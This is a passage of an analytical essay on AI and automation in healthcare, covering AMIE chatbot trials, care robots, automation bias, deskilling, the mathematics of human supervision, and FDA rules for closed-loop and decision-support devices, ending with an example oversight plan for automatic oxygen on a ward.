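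Most patients rated the conversation favourably, and their general attitude to AI improved. In interviews with 20 of them, many called AMIE empathetic and said they felt understood, without the pressure of a clinic. They were less sure that it was honest and would keep their information confidential. But patients gave their ratings after the supervising doctor had answered their questions and corrected any errors, so some of their satisfaction may have come from talking to the doctor. The study had no comparison group.

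The participants were also an easier group for AMIE than patients in general use would be. They all had a computer and spoke English as their main language, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. The study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancy. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed much longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe.

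AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Reviewers who did not know the source judged its diagnoses and treatment plans about as good overall as the clinic's, though the clinic's plans were more practical and better value. The comparison was unequal because the clinic's staff could examine the patient, and many had read AMIE's conversation first.

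Any gain in human contact would come at the appointment. Ten clinicians told interviewers that patients arrived with a clearer story, which left more time for advice and building a relationship. That would be a good use of a machine, but the evidence is only ten people's impressions. Clinicians also reported in 16 of 60 returned questionnaires that they had no chance to read the conversation beforehand. In those cases, patients may have had to tell the whole story twice.

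Other agents work under different kinds of supervision, which Brodeur and colleagues summarise:

| Agent | What it does | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE, Boston study | Takes a history and suggests diagnoses | A doctor watches every chat live |
| Mo, from the health company Alan | Answers patients' health questions | A doctor rates every reply within 15 minutes |
| Hippocratic AI's agents | Low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis | The agent can hand the patient over to a nurse |
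| Therabot | Talks about mental health problems | Staff monitor all replies and contact the patient if one is unsafe |

Live supervision occupies a doctor for the whole conversation, so it would cancel most of the saving in ordinary use. Checking a reply 15 minutes later takes less time, but the patient may already have acted on it.

A much larger test appeared in October 2026. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots through Google's health app. One was a general chatbot with few instructions, and the other two followed a structured plan for preparing someone to see a doctor. Clinicians rated the structured agents' conversations as more thorough and better suited to the patient than the general chatbot's, and about equally safe. Users of the structured agents were also more likely to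 feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Participants took the survey straight after the chat, so it did not measure whether their appointments went better. Every group talked to a machine, so the study did not compare the agents with a nurse on the phone.

A Google study in *Nature* compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in managing illness over time. Specialists who did not know which was which rated AMIE's overall reasoning as equal to the doctors' and its plans as more precise. The patients were actors, who can judge whether a reply sounds kind but have no real illness to worry about. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces the missing comparison, a trial in which real patients across the United States receive either AI-supported online care or standard practice. The trial has started but has no results yet.

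### Caring words and who wrote them

People can find a machine's words more caring than a clinician's. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues showed more than 1,400 members of an American health system's patient panel replies to invented patient messages. On average, people slightly preferred the AI's drafts to clinicians' and felt more cared for by them. Satisfaction was only slightly lower when the reply named AI as its author. The AI's drafts were longer and more detailed, so people may have liked the kind of answer a doctor with more time would write.

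People seem to value sympathy more when they think it comes from a person. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports nine experiments in which 6,282 people described their own emotional experiences and received replies written by AI. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive than those who believed it came from AI. The gap was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and smaller for those that mainly showed understanding. The participants were not patients, but it makes sense that patients would also value sympathy less if they believed nobody felt it.

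A clear explanation of test results is nearly as useful when the patient knows that software wrote it. A message of condolence may be less comforting when the patient knows this, and a hospital that hid the source to preserve the comfort would be misleading the patient.

### Deception and lost company

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow made an influential case against care robots in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They argue that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that it is wrong to replace real company with an imitation. They also predict that homes under financial pressure will use robots to cut staff, whatever the designers intend. On that view, even a floor-cleaning robot can do harm, because the cleaner it replaces may be one of the few people a resident talks to.

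Whether Paro deceives a resident depends on what she believes. A woman who strokes it knowing that it is a machine has not been fooled, any more than someone who cries at a film. A woman with dementia may think the seal is alive however often staff explain, and she may also be calmer with it in her lap. The Sparrows would answer that a good life includes real relationships as well as the feeling of having them. This is plausible, since few people would want a convincing copy to replace their children's visits, even if they would never find out. But the objection has much less force against giving her the seal during hours when nobody would have come than against using it to replace visits.

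Much therefore depends on whether the prediction about staff is correct. The Japanese studies have so far found no sign that homes with robots employ fewer people, although they can't rule out a fall in hours. In the government survey, however, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often, which is a warning sign. Some of the visits no longer made would have woken residents needlessly, but others may have been a resident's only conversation of the evening. Staff numbers don't show which kind of visit was lost, so a trial of monitoring robots should also record how long staff spend talking to residents and touching them.

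### What caregivers stand to lose

Shannon Vallor's *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) argues that caregivers who hand their work to machines may lose the chance to develop the patience and empathy that looking after a dependent person can teach. Wright's care workers would probably agree, since Allison reports that they liked the job largely because of its slow, human pace, despite low pay and little status.

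Vallor does not conclude that people should do everything by hand. An exhausted caregiver may become resentful instead of patient, and a machine that takes on some of the work could help that person go on caring. Injury can also lead caregivers to quit; among people who had left care work in Japan, 14% gave lower back pain as a reason. It would be unfair to expect badly paid workers, most of them women, to damage their backs to improve their character.

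Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which nursing staff are broadly more open to machines helping with physically demanding tasks than with feeding, bathing or companionship. But lifting someone out of bed is both physically demanding and intimate, which is why the Hug lift caused such trouble. A home could let each worker and resident decide whether to use the lift, instead of making a rule for everyone.

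Ulrich and colleagues (2026) ask in *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* whether AI could take over a nurse's role as a moral agent, roughly someone who can judge what is right and answer for acting on it. They argue it should not, because patients come to hospital to be heard, seen and valued by skilled professionals. This is only partly true of patients, since some of AMIE's users felt heard by the chatbot and found it easier to talk to because it was not a person.

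The argument is stronger when a nurse has to refuse an instruction, as Adam Hart did when a sepsis alert led to an order to give fluid to a dialysis patient. Designers could program software to check for a dialysis catheter. But if the software made the wrong choice, it could not be ashamed, apologise to the family or lose its licence, and a person would still have to answer for what happened.

### When the alternative is rushed care or none

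Mark Coeckelbergh answers critics of care machines in *Health care, capabilities, and AI assistive technologies* (2010) by pointing out that if good care always requires real feeling, much human care fails the test too. A tired worker who washes eight people before breakfast may feel nothing for any of them. Coeckelbergh proposes judging care by what it enables a person to do and be, including staying healthy and having relationships. By this standard, a lift that gets a resident to the lunch table would do better than a robotic seal that keeps her quiet in her room, even if she enjoyed the seal.

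The best defence of care machines is that critics often compare them with a kind, unhurried nurse who is not available. At three in the morning, when one worker covers a whole corridor, a frightened resident may have to choose between a robotic seal and nobody. A patient with a worrying symptom and an appointment five days away may have to choose between a chatbot and an internet search. If those are the real choices, withholding a safe machine does not protect any human contact.

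The defence depends on whether its claim about the alternative is true. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, reject the idea that the United States has a shortage of nurses. Their report comes from the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of AI companies, and should be read as advocacy. It opens with a patient throwing a shoe at the screen of an "AI nurse" because he wants to talk to a human. His nurse, Susan, is a fictional composite of several nurses' experiences, so the scene is not evidence of how patients usually react. Their objection still deserves an answer, because if hospitals could hire more nurses and choose not to, a lack of staff is a poor excuse for replacing them.

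Japan's shortage is partly of this kind. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, barely above the average minimum wage of 902. Better pay would presumably attract more of them, but it might not end the shortage, because Japan's working-age population is shrinking and many of the extra workers would have to leave other jobs that also need doing.

A care home that buys a machine for 200,000 yen, the price at which the usual subsidy reached its limit, gives up about 207 hours of a care worker's time at 965 yen an hour. If the machine lasts five years, that is just under seven minutes a day, ignoring repairs, training and other employment costs. A bed sensor could easily save a night shift more time than that. Residents would then have more company than the same money could have bought in wages if staff spent the saved time with them, but less if the manager used it to cut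 a shift, as the Sparrows predicted.

That decision affects residents, but they often have no part in it. At Wright's care home, it was mainly the staff who objected to the robots, while some residents enjoyed them. The Sparrows themselves proposed testing the use of robots by bringing older people into the discussion. Residents may well disagree with one another. One might prefer a machine to being lifted by a stranger, while for another, being lifted out of bed may be the only time anyone holds her that day.

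## Why it is hard to supervise a machine that usually works

The doctors who watched AMIE's 100 conversations in Boston never had to stop one. After another thousand like those, most people would watch less closely and could be slow to react when a conversation went wrong. A nurse supervising an oxygen controller or an insulin pump faces the same difficulty, because supervisors get little practice at catching mistakes when a machine rarely makes them.

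The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which uses examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can. People keep the tasks that the designers did not know how to automate, and they gain two new ones, watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

### What the machine leaves for people to do

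Automatic norepinephrine pumps, for example, keep blood pressure from falling too low during surgery. When a controller adjusts the pump 1,000 times in an operation, the anaesthetist no longer makes the 15 or so adjustments they would make by hand, and mostly watches.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. The glucose sensors that Abbott recalled had this weakness, because the high-glucose alarm relied on the sensor's own faulty readings. Asking people to write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy a number without noticing what it is.

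Skills also fade without practice. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. An expert who has only monitored the process for years may control it like a beginner. If an out-of-practice anaesthetist gives too much norepinephrine and then too little, it becomes hard to tell whether the swings in blood pressure come from the patient or the dosing.

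Plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An anaesthetist whose controller suddenly stops doesn't have that time, because norepinephrine wears off within minutes. Operators can shut down some plants while they look for the fault, but an anaesthetist has to keep the patient stable throughout. A controller that has been compensating for blood loss may also have hidden the bleeding until the controller reached its limit. The anaesthetist therefore takes over in the hardest cases, out of practice and with little warning.

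The hospital installed the controller because it holds blood pressure better than staff do, yet expects staff to judge whether the controller is right, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". Nobody can check 1,000 changes as they happen, so an anaesthetist can judge only whether the overall result looks acceptable. When the anaesthetist and the controller disagree, it isn't obvious which to follow.

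Some steps of the argument have better support than others. The comparison of experienced operators with beginners did not track anyone losing a skill over time. Most ward nurses also do not watch one screen for half an hour. A nurse is more likely to be busy with another patient when the machine fails, which is a problem of workload rather than boredom.

Later experiments support the general pattern. Eighteen of them, mostly with students, compared lighter and heavier automation of the same task. Sixteen measured performance while the machine was working, and people did better with more automation in 12 of those. Nine also measured how well people did the task by hand when the machine broke down. More automation made them worse at this in five experiments and made no difference in three. The harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, though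 only six experiments tested that change.

A closed loop chooses the action itself, whereas an alarm or risk score leaves the choice to staff. If the pattern from the pooled analysis of 18 experiments holds in hospitals, closed loops should give the best routine control and the worst recoveries from failure. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the criteria for choosing the experiments were reasonable, but they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. The analysis also recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

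### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In most medical experiments on this bias, researchers deliberately give clinicians wrong advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on the standard scale for how suspicious it looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

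| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

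Training doctors to use AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which doctors worked through written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious mistakes deliberately inserted. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

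Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the largest of these studies with nurses, which tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on ten intensive care cases. Participants saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and rated how concerned they were. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI prediction of whether the patient would need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither. The researchers scored participants on how well their ratings separated the emergencies from the other patients.

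*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones. A loss of 100% means participants were no more worried about the real emergencies than about the stable patients. Above 100%, they were more worried about the stable patients. The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and its misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge those cases too.

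These extremes come from the cases where the prediction was furthest from the truth, so they are not typical. The study also included only 12 licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about experienced staff. In all of these experiments, the patients were on paper or on a screen, and participants could not go and look at them. But participants did have to make a decision before anything happened, whereas a closed loop acts without one, so a nurse who trusts it may never check.

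### Losing a skill

Deskilling happens when people lose a skill they no longer practise because a machine does the work. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, because patients of doctors with higher detection rates have less bowel cancer later.

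Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced the software at the end of 2021. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate fell by about one-fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

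The Hospitalist reports that after the software arrived, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. This makes the finding more convincing, because doctors could not reserve the difficult or the easy patients for the software.

But the key comparison, between the earlier and later months, was not randomised. The patients may have differed, the doctors may have been busier, and there was no group of centres without AI to show whether detection was falling anyway. Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill. Doctors used to having suspicious spots marked for them may instead have searched less carefully when the marks were missing. That would still harm patients, but a reminder might reverse it much faster than retraining could restore a lost skill.

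The finding also doesn't settle whether the software does more harm than good overall. Suppose AI raises detection by 5 percentage points when it is on (an invented figure), and past use of it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. A clinic that uses it for 90% of patients gains 3.9 points on average, while one that uses it for half loses 0.5. The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent studies in ordinary practice have questioned the gains from earlier randomised trials, and that evidence on how AI changes doctors' own skill over time is scarce.

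There is even less evidence for bedside care. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that they seldom discussed deskilling and had not systematically tested for it by following clinicians over time. An interview study in intensive care suggested that more automation could make staff worse at detecting and responding to a system's errors, but interviews cannot measure this effect.

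The risk probably varies with the task. Turning an oxygen valve takes little skill, whereas weaning a patient from a ventilator takes judgement that staff develop by doing it. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained from manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills. A hospital that automates weaning could look safe for a decade, until most of the people who had learned to do it by hand retired. Patients can lose practice too. In Lakshman and colleagues' insulin study, some struggled to go back to counting carbohydrates after only eight weeks.

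### When a human check adds errors

It seems obvious that a person checking a machine can only make care safer. But a supervisor can also stop the machine when it is right. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the supervisor catches and corrects, and *w* the share of the machine's correct actions that the supervisor wrongly overrides. Supervision reduces the number of errors only when:

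e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose the machine is wrong in 1% of cases, and the supervisor catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its correct actions. The supervisor removes errors in 0.4% of cases and adds them in 1.98%, so the error rate rises from 1% to 2.58%. Correct actions outnumber errors by so much that wrongly overriding even 2% of them adds more errors than the supervisor removes. The table shows this example for 10,000 cases, then the results of changing one figure at a time.

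| Situation | Machine's errors | Removed | Added | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |
| Supervisor catches every error | 100 | 100 | 198 | 198 |
| Supervisor wrongly overrides only 0.2% | 100 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Machine is wrong in 5% of cases | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| Machine is wrong in 10% of cases | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |

This supervisor would become useful if they wrongly overrode less than about 0.4% of the machine's correct actions, but catching every error would not be enough on its own. If the supervisor's performance stays the same, supervision helps only when the machine is wrong in at least 4.8% of cases. Useful supervision gets harder as machines improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and a supervisor who rarely sees one may catch a smaller share of them.

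The mammogram study allows a rough test with real people. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms. From the percentages above, very experienced radiologists would have got about 28.5 right, only half a mammogram more than the suggestions. Inexperienced readers would have got about 25 right, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. Choosing a mammogram category takes finer judgement than telling whether a pump has failed, and choosing a neighbouring category may do no harm, so wrong overrides were probably more common in the study than at the bedside.

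The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they aren't. If a nurse needlessly turns the oxygen down by a litre, the reading drops and someone turns it back up. But a controller that follows a frozen signal could give an infant far too much oxygen for hours. In the first example, supervision would be worthwhile if an uncaught machine error did more than about five times as much harm as a wrong override.

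Supervisors also do better if they focus on the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose a warning light flags 500 of the 10,000 cases, and these contain half of the machine's 100 errors. A supervisor who reviews only those 500, and still catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrules 2% of correct decisions, removes 20 errors and adds 9, leaving 89. Meehl's advice to overrule a formula only for a clear "broken-leg" fact similarly keeps wrong overrides rare.

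Checking also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before a heart procedure to give instructions and answer questions. The head of the unit told Scientific American that Sofiya had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse at the hospital testified that nurses still had to check its work, and the time they spend doing so must be subtracted from the hours saved.

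### Pressure not to override

A supervisor who sees an error still has to feel free to act on it. In August 2026 the polling company Black Book Research surveyed 202 US nurses about AI in their hospitals, mostly risk alerts, record systems and staffing software. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% felt safe overriding the AI, 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context.

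If nurses have to explain overriding the software but not following it, a tired nurse has a reason to follow it even when it is probably wrong. The nurse may also expect more blame for a mistake made by overriding the software than for one made by following it. Of the nurses surveyed, 51% said their hospitals used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching.

This pressure can also hide evidence that a machine is failing. A third of the nurses were less willing to report a near miss, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. A hospital with few overrides and incident reports might conclude that its software works well, even if nurses have only stopped challenging it or reporting problems.

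The poll had only 202 respondents, and a commercial company's sample may not represent nurses in general. Even if the sample were random, the 38% could be off by about 7 points either way. Nurses' unions have also campaigned on the issue. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that many members of National Nurses United disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and handover notes, but we can't tell from this whether the nurses or the AI were right.

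*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and classed 27% as too trusting of AI, 41% as balanced and 32% as resistant. The resistant nurses most often intended to override alerts, but they also felt least able to speak up in their teams without being punished for it. Nurses who feel unsafe speaking up may therefore still override alerts but keep their doubts to themselves, which would make it harder for colleagues to correct a bad override or tell the manufacturer about a real fault. The survey measured intentions at one moment, so it can't show what these nurses did or whether their resistance to AI came before their fear of speaking up.

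### When people do catch errors

People do catch some errors. Adam Hart refused to give the fluid to the woman with the dialysis catheter, and a supervising doctor noticed that AMIE had the date of an operation wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that catching an error depends on whether it is detectable, whether the person can recognise it and whether the available response works.

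Hart could see the catheter and knew what it meant for a patient about to receive fluid. But seeing the right facts isn't always enough. The nursing students had vital signs and test results in front of them, but the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed everything else. Hart learned about the catheter by examining the patient, and a fact learned that way is probably harder to ignore than one shown on the same screen as the machine's answer.

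The mammogram study suggests that expertise helps, but AI Frontiers argues that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI mistake. The findings may differ because the tasks differ. A specialist who reads mammograms all day gets a lot of practice at one judgement, while a general nurse's experience is spread across many kinds of judgement.

Explanations from the software have had mixed results. The notes in the nursing study made little difference, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The format of the explanation may matter. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists relied on AI more appropriately when it explained its reasoning step by step, but were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning gives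 a reader particular claims to check against the scan, whereas a list may make a wrong answer look thorough.

A warning about the specific case can help as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half the doctors also received ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

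Three other AI models set the colour of the light, so doctors were partly relying on AI to decide when to doubt the first model. This can work if the models make different mistakes. If they all miss the same thing, the light stays green and the doctor has even less reason to look.

Supervisors also need enough time and authority to respond. The doctors watching AMIE had one conversation to follow and could interrupt it at any time. Hart had neither advantage, and the order changed only when a doctor stepped in.

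## Who sets the target, who can stop the machine, and what the rules require

Supervisors have the time and authority to step in only if their hospital gives them both. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that a hospital assigns it to particular people, trains them and gives them time for it. Telling a nurse with five patients to watch the machine does not meet any of these conditions.

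### Approving, watching, setting limits and auditing

A person can approve each action before the machine takes it, watch the machine and stop it if necessary, set its targets and limits in advance, or audit its records afterwards. The choice depends mainly on how soon a mistake would do harm.

| Form of oversight | Time available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Hours or days | A doctor decides whether to remove a breathing tube |
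| Watching, with power to stop | Minutes | A doctor follows AMIE's conversation with a patient |
| Setting targets and limits in advance | Seconds | A cardiologist programs how long an ICD waits before treating |
| Auditing afterwards | Days to months | An engineer searches ventilator records for frozen oxygen signals |

Nobody can approve a shock that has to come within 20 seconds, so people must use their judgement beforehand, when they choose the ICD's settings, such as those that MADIT-RIT compared.

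A fast closed loop would lose most of its benefit if a person had to approve each action. An insulin pump that recalculates every five minutes does so 288 times a day. A nurse who took 30 seconds to approve each result would spend 2.4 hours a day on one patient. No one could approve every change made by an oxygen device that resets the flow every second.

Requiring approval only for larger changes would save work, but the patient would still have to wait. In the simple model of oxygen drifting out of range, the patient spends about 15 minutes a day out of range if a device checks every minute and treatment takes five minutes to work. If each correction also waited 20 minutes for a nurse's approval, that would rise to about 70 minutes.

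Audits can find faults that no one at the bedside would notice, though they come too late for a patient who has already been harmed. An oximeter's bias on dark skin, for example, shows up only when someone compares many readings with blood tests. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who corrects a single output from the developers who look for problems across many cases and the compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts.

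A device that sets its own target takes over a decision that there is usually time to discuss with a clinician and the patient. A hospital could therefore reasonably let the device adjust the dose on its own but require a clinician to approve any new target.

### Safeguards against a wrong dose

A dose limit reduces the harm a machine can do when other safeguards fail. On the infant ventilator with the frozen signal, the oxygen stopped rising only when it reached the upper limit set by staff. Some treatments also need a lower limit. The FDA's example is an anaesthesia machine, which should never deliver gas with less than 21% oxygen. A tight upper limit can prevent a patient from getting enough treatment, so the FDA recommends alerting staff when a device has been at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

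A second sensor can reveal that the first is wrong, provided the two don't fail together. Suppose each sensor gives a dangerously false reading on one night in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both will be wrong on about one night in a million. If a tenth of the faults affect both sensors, both will be wrong on about one night in 10,000. Two oximeters that use the same technology could share its bias on dark skin, so an occasional blood test is a better check for that error. When two sensors disagree, the device can't determine which is right and has to call someone.

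Software can reject some false signals without a second sensor. A reading may be false if it never changes, if it jumps faster than the body could change, or if it is a pulse rate that disagrees with the heart monitor. The FDA warns that a sensor accurate enough for a person to read may not be accurate enough to control a treatment.

### A safe fallback and a workable handover

In the FDA's example of a fallback mode, a drug pump loses its sensor, alerts the user and continues at a preset rate. The right fallback depends on the treatment. Stopping norepinephrine could make blood pressure collapse within minutes, so holding a recent rate is usually safer. An insulin pump that has lost its sensor can return to the wearer's usual background rate, but it shouldn't add corrections based on old readings. For oxygen, the last flow may be a poor choice if a failing signal has already driven it up,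 as in the SAVE-O2 AI nosebleed, and the average flow from before the signal deteriorated would be safer.

The person taking over needs to know what the machine has been doing. The FDA recommends showing why the device changed mode, how much treatment it has given and how the patient's vital signs have changed. Before automatic control resumes, the device should also prompt staff to enter any treatment they gave by hand in the meantime. Otherwise an insulin pump might add a full dose to one that a nurse has just injected.

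A handover works only if:

time until harm > time to notice + time to arrive + time to understand + time to act

Suppose a nurse notices a norepinephrine alarm after 20 seconds, takes 65 seconds to arrive (the average in the bed alarm study), and needs a minute to understand the problem and another to fix it. The total is almost three and a half minutes, which may be too long if the pump has stopped. A pump that holds a safe rate for 15 minutes gives the nurse ample time. Hospitals should plan for slow responses as well as average ones. An alarm also has to reach staff outside the room, first on a particular nurse's phone and then on someone else's if that nurse doesn't answer.

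The FDA recommends testing this with real users. If a manufacturer relies on staff to recognise a dangerous situation and intervene, it should provide results showing that they can. This may require tests in actual care, because some errors people make with automation don't appear in simulations.

Logs let investigators reconstruct what went wrong. They should include sensor readings, doses, changes of mode and every time a person stepped in.

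Staff also need to keep practising the manual task. The FDA suggests simulations in which trainees experience an automation failure, a missing alarm or their own misplaced trust in the machine. It sets no schedule for repeating them. Simulation lets staff practise without switching off the machine on real patients, who would then get less precise treatment.

### An oversight plan for automatic oxygen on a ward

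This example plan is for a surgical patient on the night after a bowel operation, on a ward with 24 beds and eight automatic oxygen devices. Its thresholds are invented, and a ward would have to adjust them to its own patients and staff.

The doctor prescribes an oxygen saturation range of 92–94% and a maximum flow of 6 litres a minute. For a patient with COPD who retains carbon dioxide, the range would be 88–92% and the maximum flow would be lower. The doctor also compares the oximeter's reading with a blood test. If the oximeter reads three points too high, they raise the range set on the device by three points.

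The bedside nurse puts the device's oximeter on one hand and the hospital's on the other, then checks that the alarm reaches the nurse's phone. The nurse also explains the device to the patient, who can ask to be taken off it at any time.

| What happens | What the device does | Who comes, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation stays below 88% for two minutes | Raises the flow, up to the maximum | Bedside nurse, at once |
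| Flow doubles within four hours, to at least 3 litres a minute | Continues treatment | Bedside nurse, within 15 minutes |
| Flow stays at the maximum for five minutes | Holds the maximum | Bedside nurse at once, doctor within 15 minutes |
| The two oximeters differ by more than four points for five minutes | Returns to the average flow of the last reliable hour | Bedside nurse, within five minutes |
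| The signal is poor for one minute, or saturation and pulse rate both stay exactly the same for five | Returns to the average flow of the last reliable hour | Bedside nurse, within five minutes |
| Mains power fails | Runs on its battery | Bedside nurse, within 15 minutes |

If the nurse doesn't acknowledge an alert within two minutes, it goes to the nurse in charge, and three minutes later to the doctor on call. To compare the two oximeters, the ward would need either different software from SAVE-O2 AI's or a central monitor that could do it.

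On arriving, the nurse first checks whether the tube is in place, how fast the patient is breathing and whether they answer normally, and then looks at the screen. Between alerts, the nurse checks the flow record every four hours and counts breaths from the bedside, without waking a patient who looks well.

If the patient develops pneumonia as in the earlier example, the flow doubles from 2 to 4 litres by 2 a.m. and the nurse comes by 2.15. If the nurse finds nothing wrong, the flow reaches its maximum of 6 litres at about 3 a.m. and the doctor has to come too. With a saturation alarm alone and a maximum of 15 litres, nobody would have come until after 6 a.m. With the lower maximum, however, the patient's oxygen will start to fall sooner if nobody answers.

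Any nurse can switch the device to manual control without asking permission. The nurse stays with the patient until the reading is steady and writes one line giving the reason for the switch. A nurse who leaves the device on after an alert also writes one line giving the reason, so that following the machine takes as much explaining as overriding it.

The alerts will take up some of the time that the device saves. If each of the eight patients sets off two alerts a day and each visit takes ten minutes, the ward spends 2 hours 40 minutes a day responding to them. The ward manager counts the alerts in the first month and changes any threshold that mostly produces wasted visits.

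Every week, a senior nurse and an equipment engineer review every fallback, every late response and ten randomly chosen nights without an alert. They include nights without an alert because a sensor that reads too high sets off no alarm. Every three months, they compare oximeter readings with blood tests, separately for patients with lighter and darker skin. Each nurse also practises taking over from a device with a frozen signal every three months. If staff arrive late for more than one in 20 urgent alerts, the ward uses fewer devices until they can keep up.

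### Rules for devices in the United States

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices is not binding, and manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law. It makes no specific recommendations for clinical studies, so a manufacturer could follow all of its technical advice without showing that patients recover better. For controllers that use machine learning, it mainly advises companies to describe their models and data and to discuss their plans with the agency.

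The guidance refers to the 2020 edition of IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing these controllers, for much of the detail. The standard covers fallback modes, alarms, data logs, ease of use, and how the controller should respond to disturbances, including how long it takes to settle and how far it overshoots. The FDA recommends following the standard or an equivalent method. Both documents are for manufacturers, so a hospital still has to decide how many nurses it needs to answer the alarms.

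Prompts come under different rules. A US law excludes some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The software must:

- not analyse medical images or signals, such as continuous glucose readings;
- work from medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result;
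- support a health professional's decision without directing it;
- let that professional check the basis for its recommendation independently.

The FDA considers the last condition impossible to meet when a decision is urgent, because there is too little time to check and automation bias gets worse under pressure. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is therefore regulated as a device, but software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from ordinary records can be exempt. Most sepsis alerts would count as devices for the same reason. The wrist monitor in Khanna and colleagues' trial would also count, because it analyses a continuous signal, but a simple reminder that a doctor's order is due would not.

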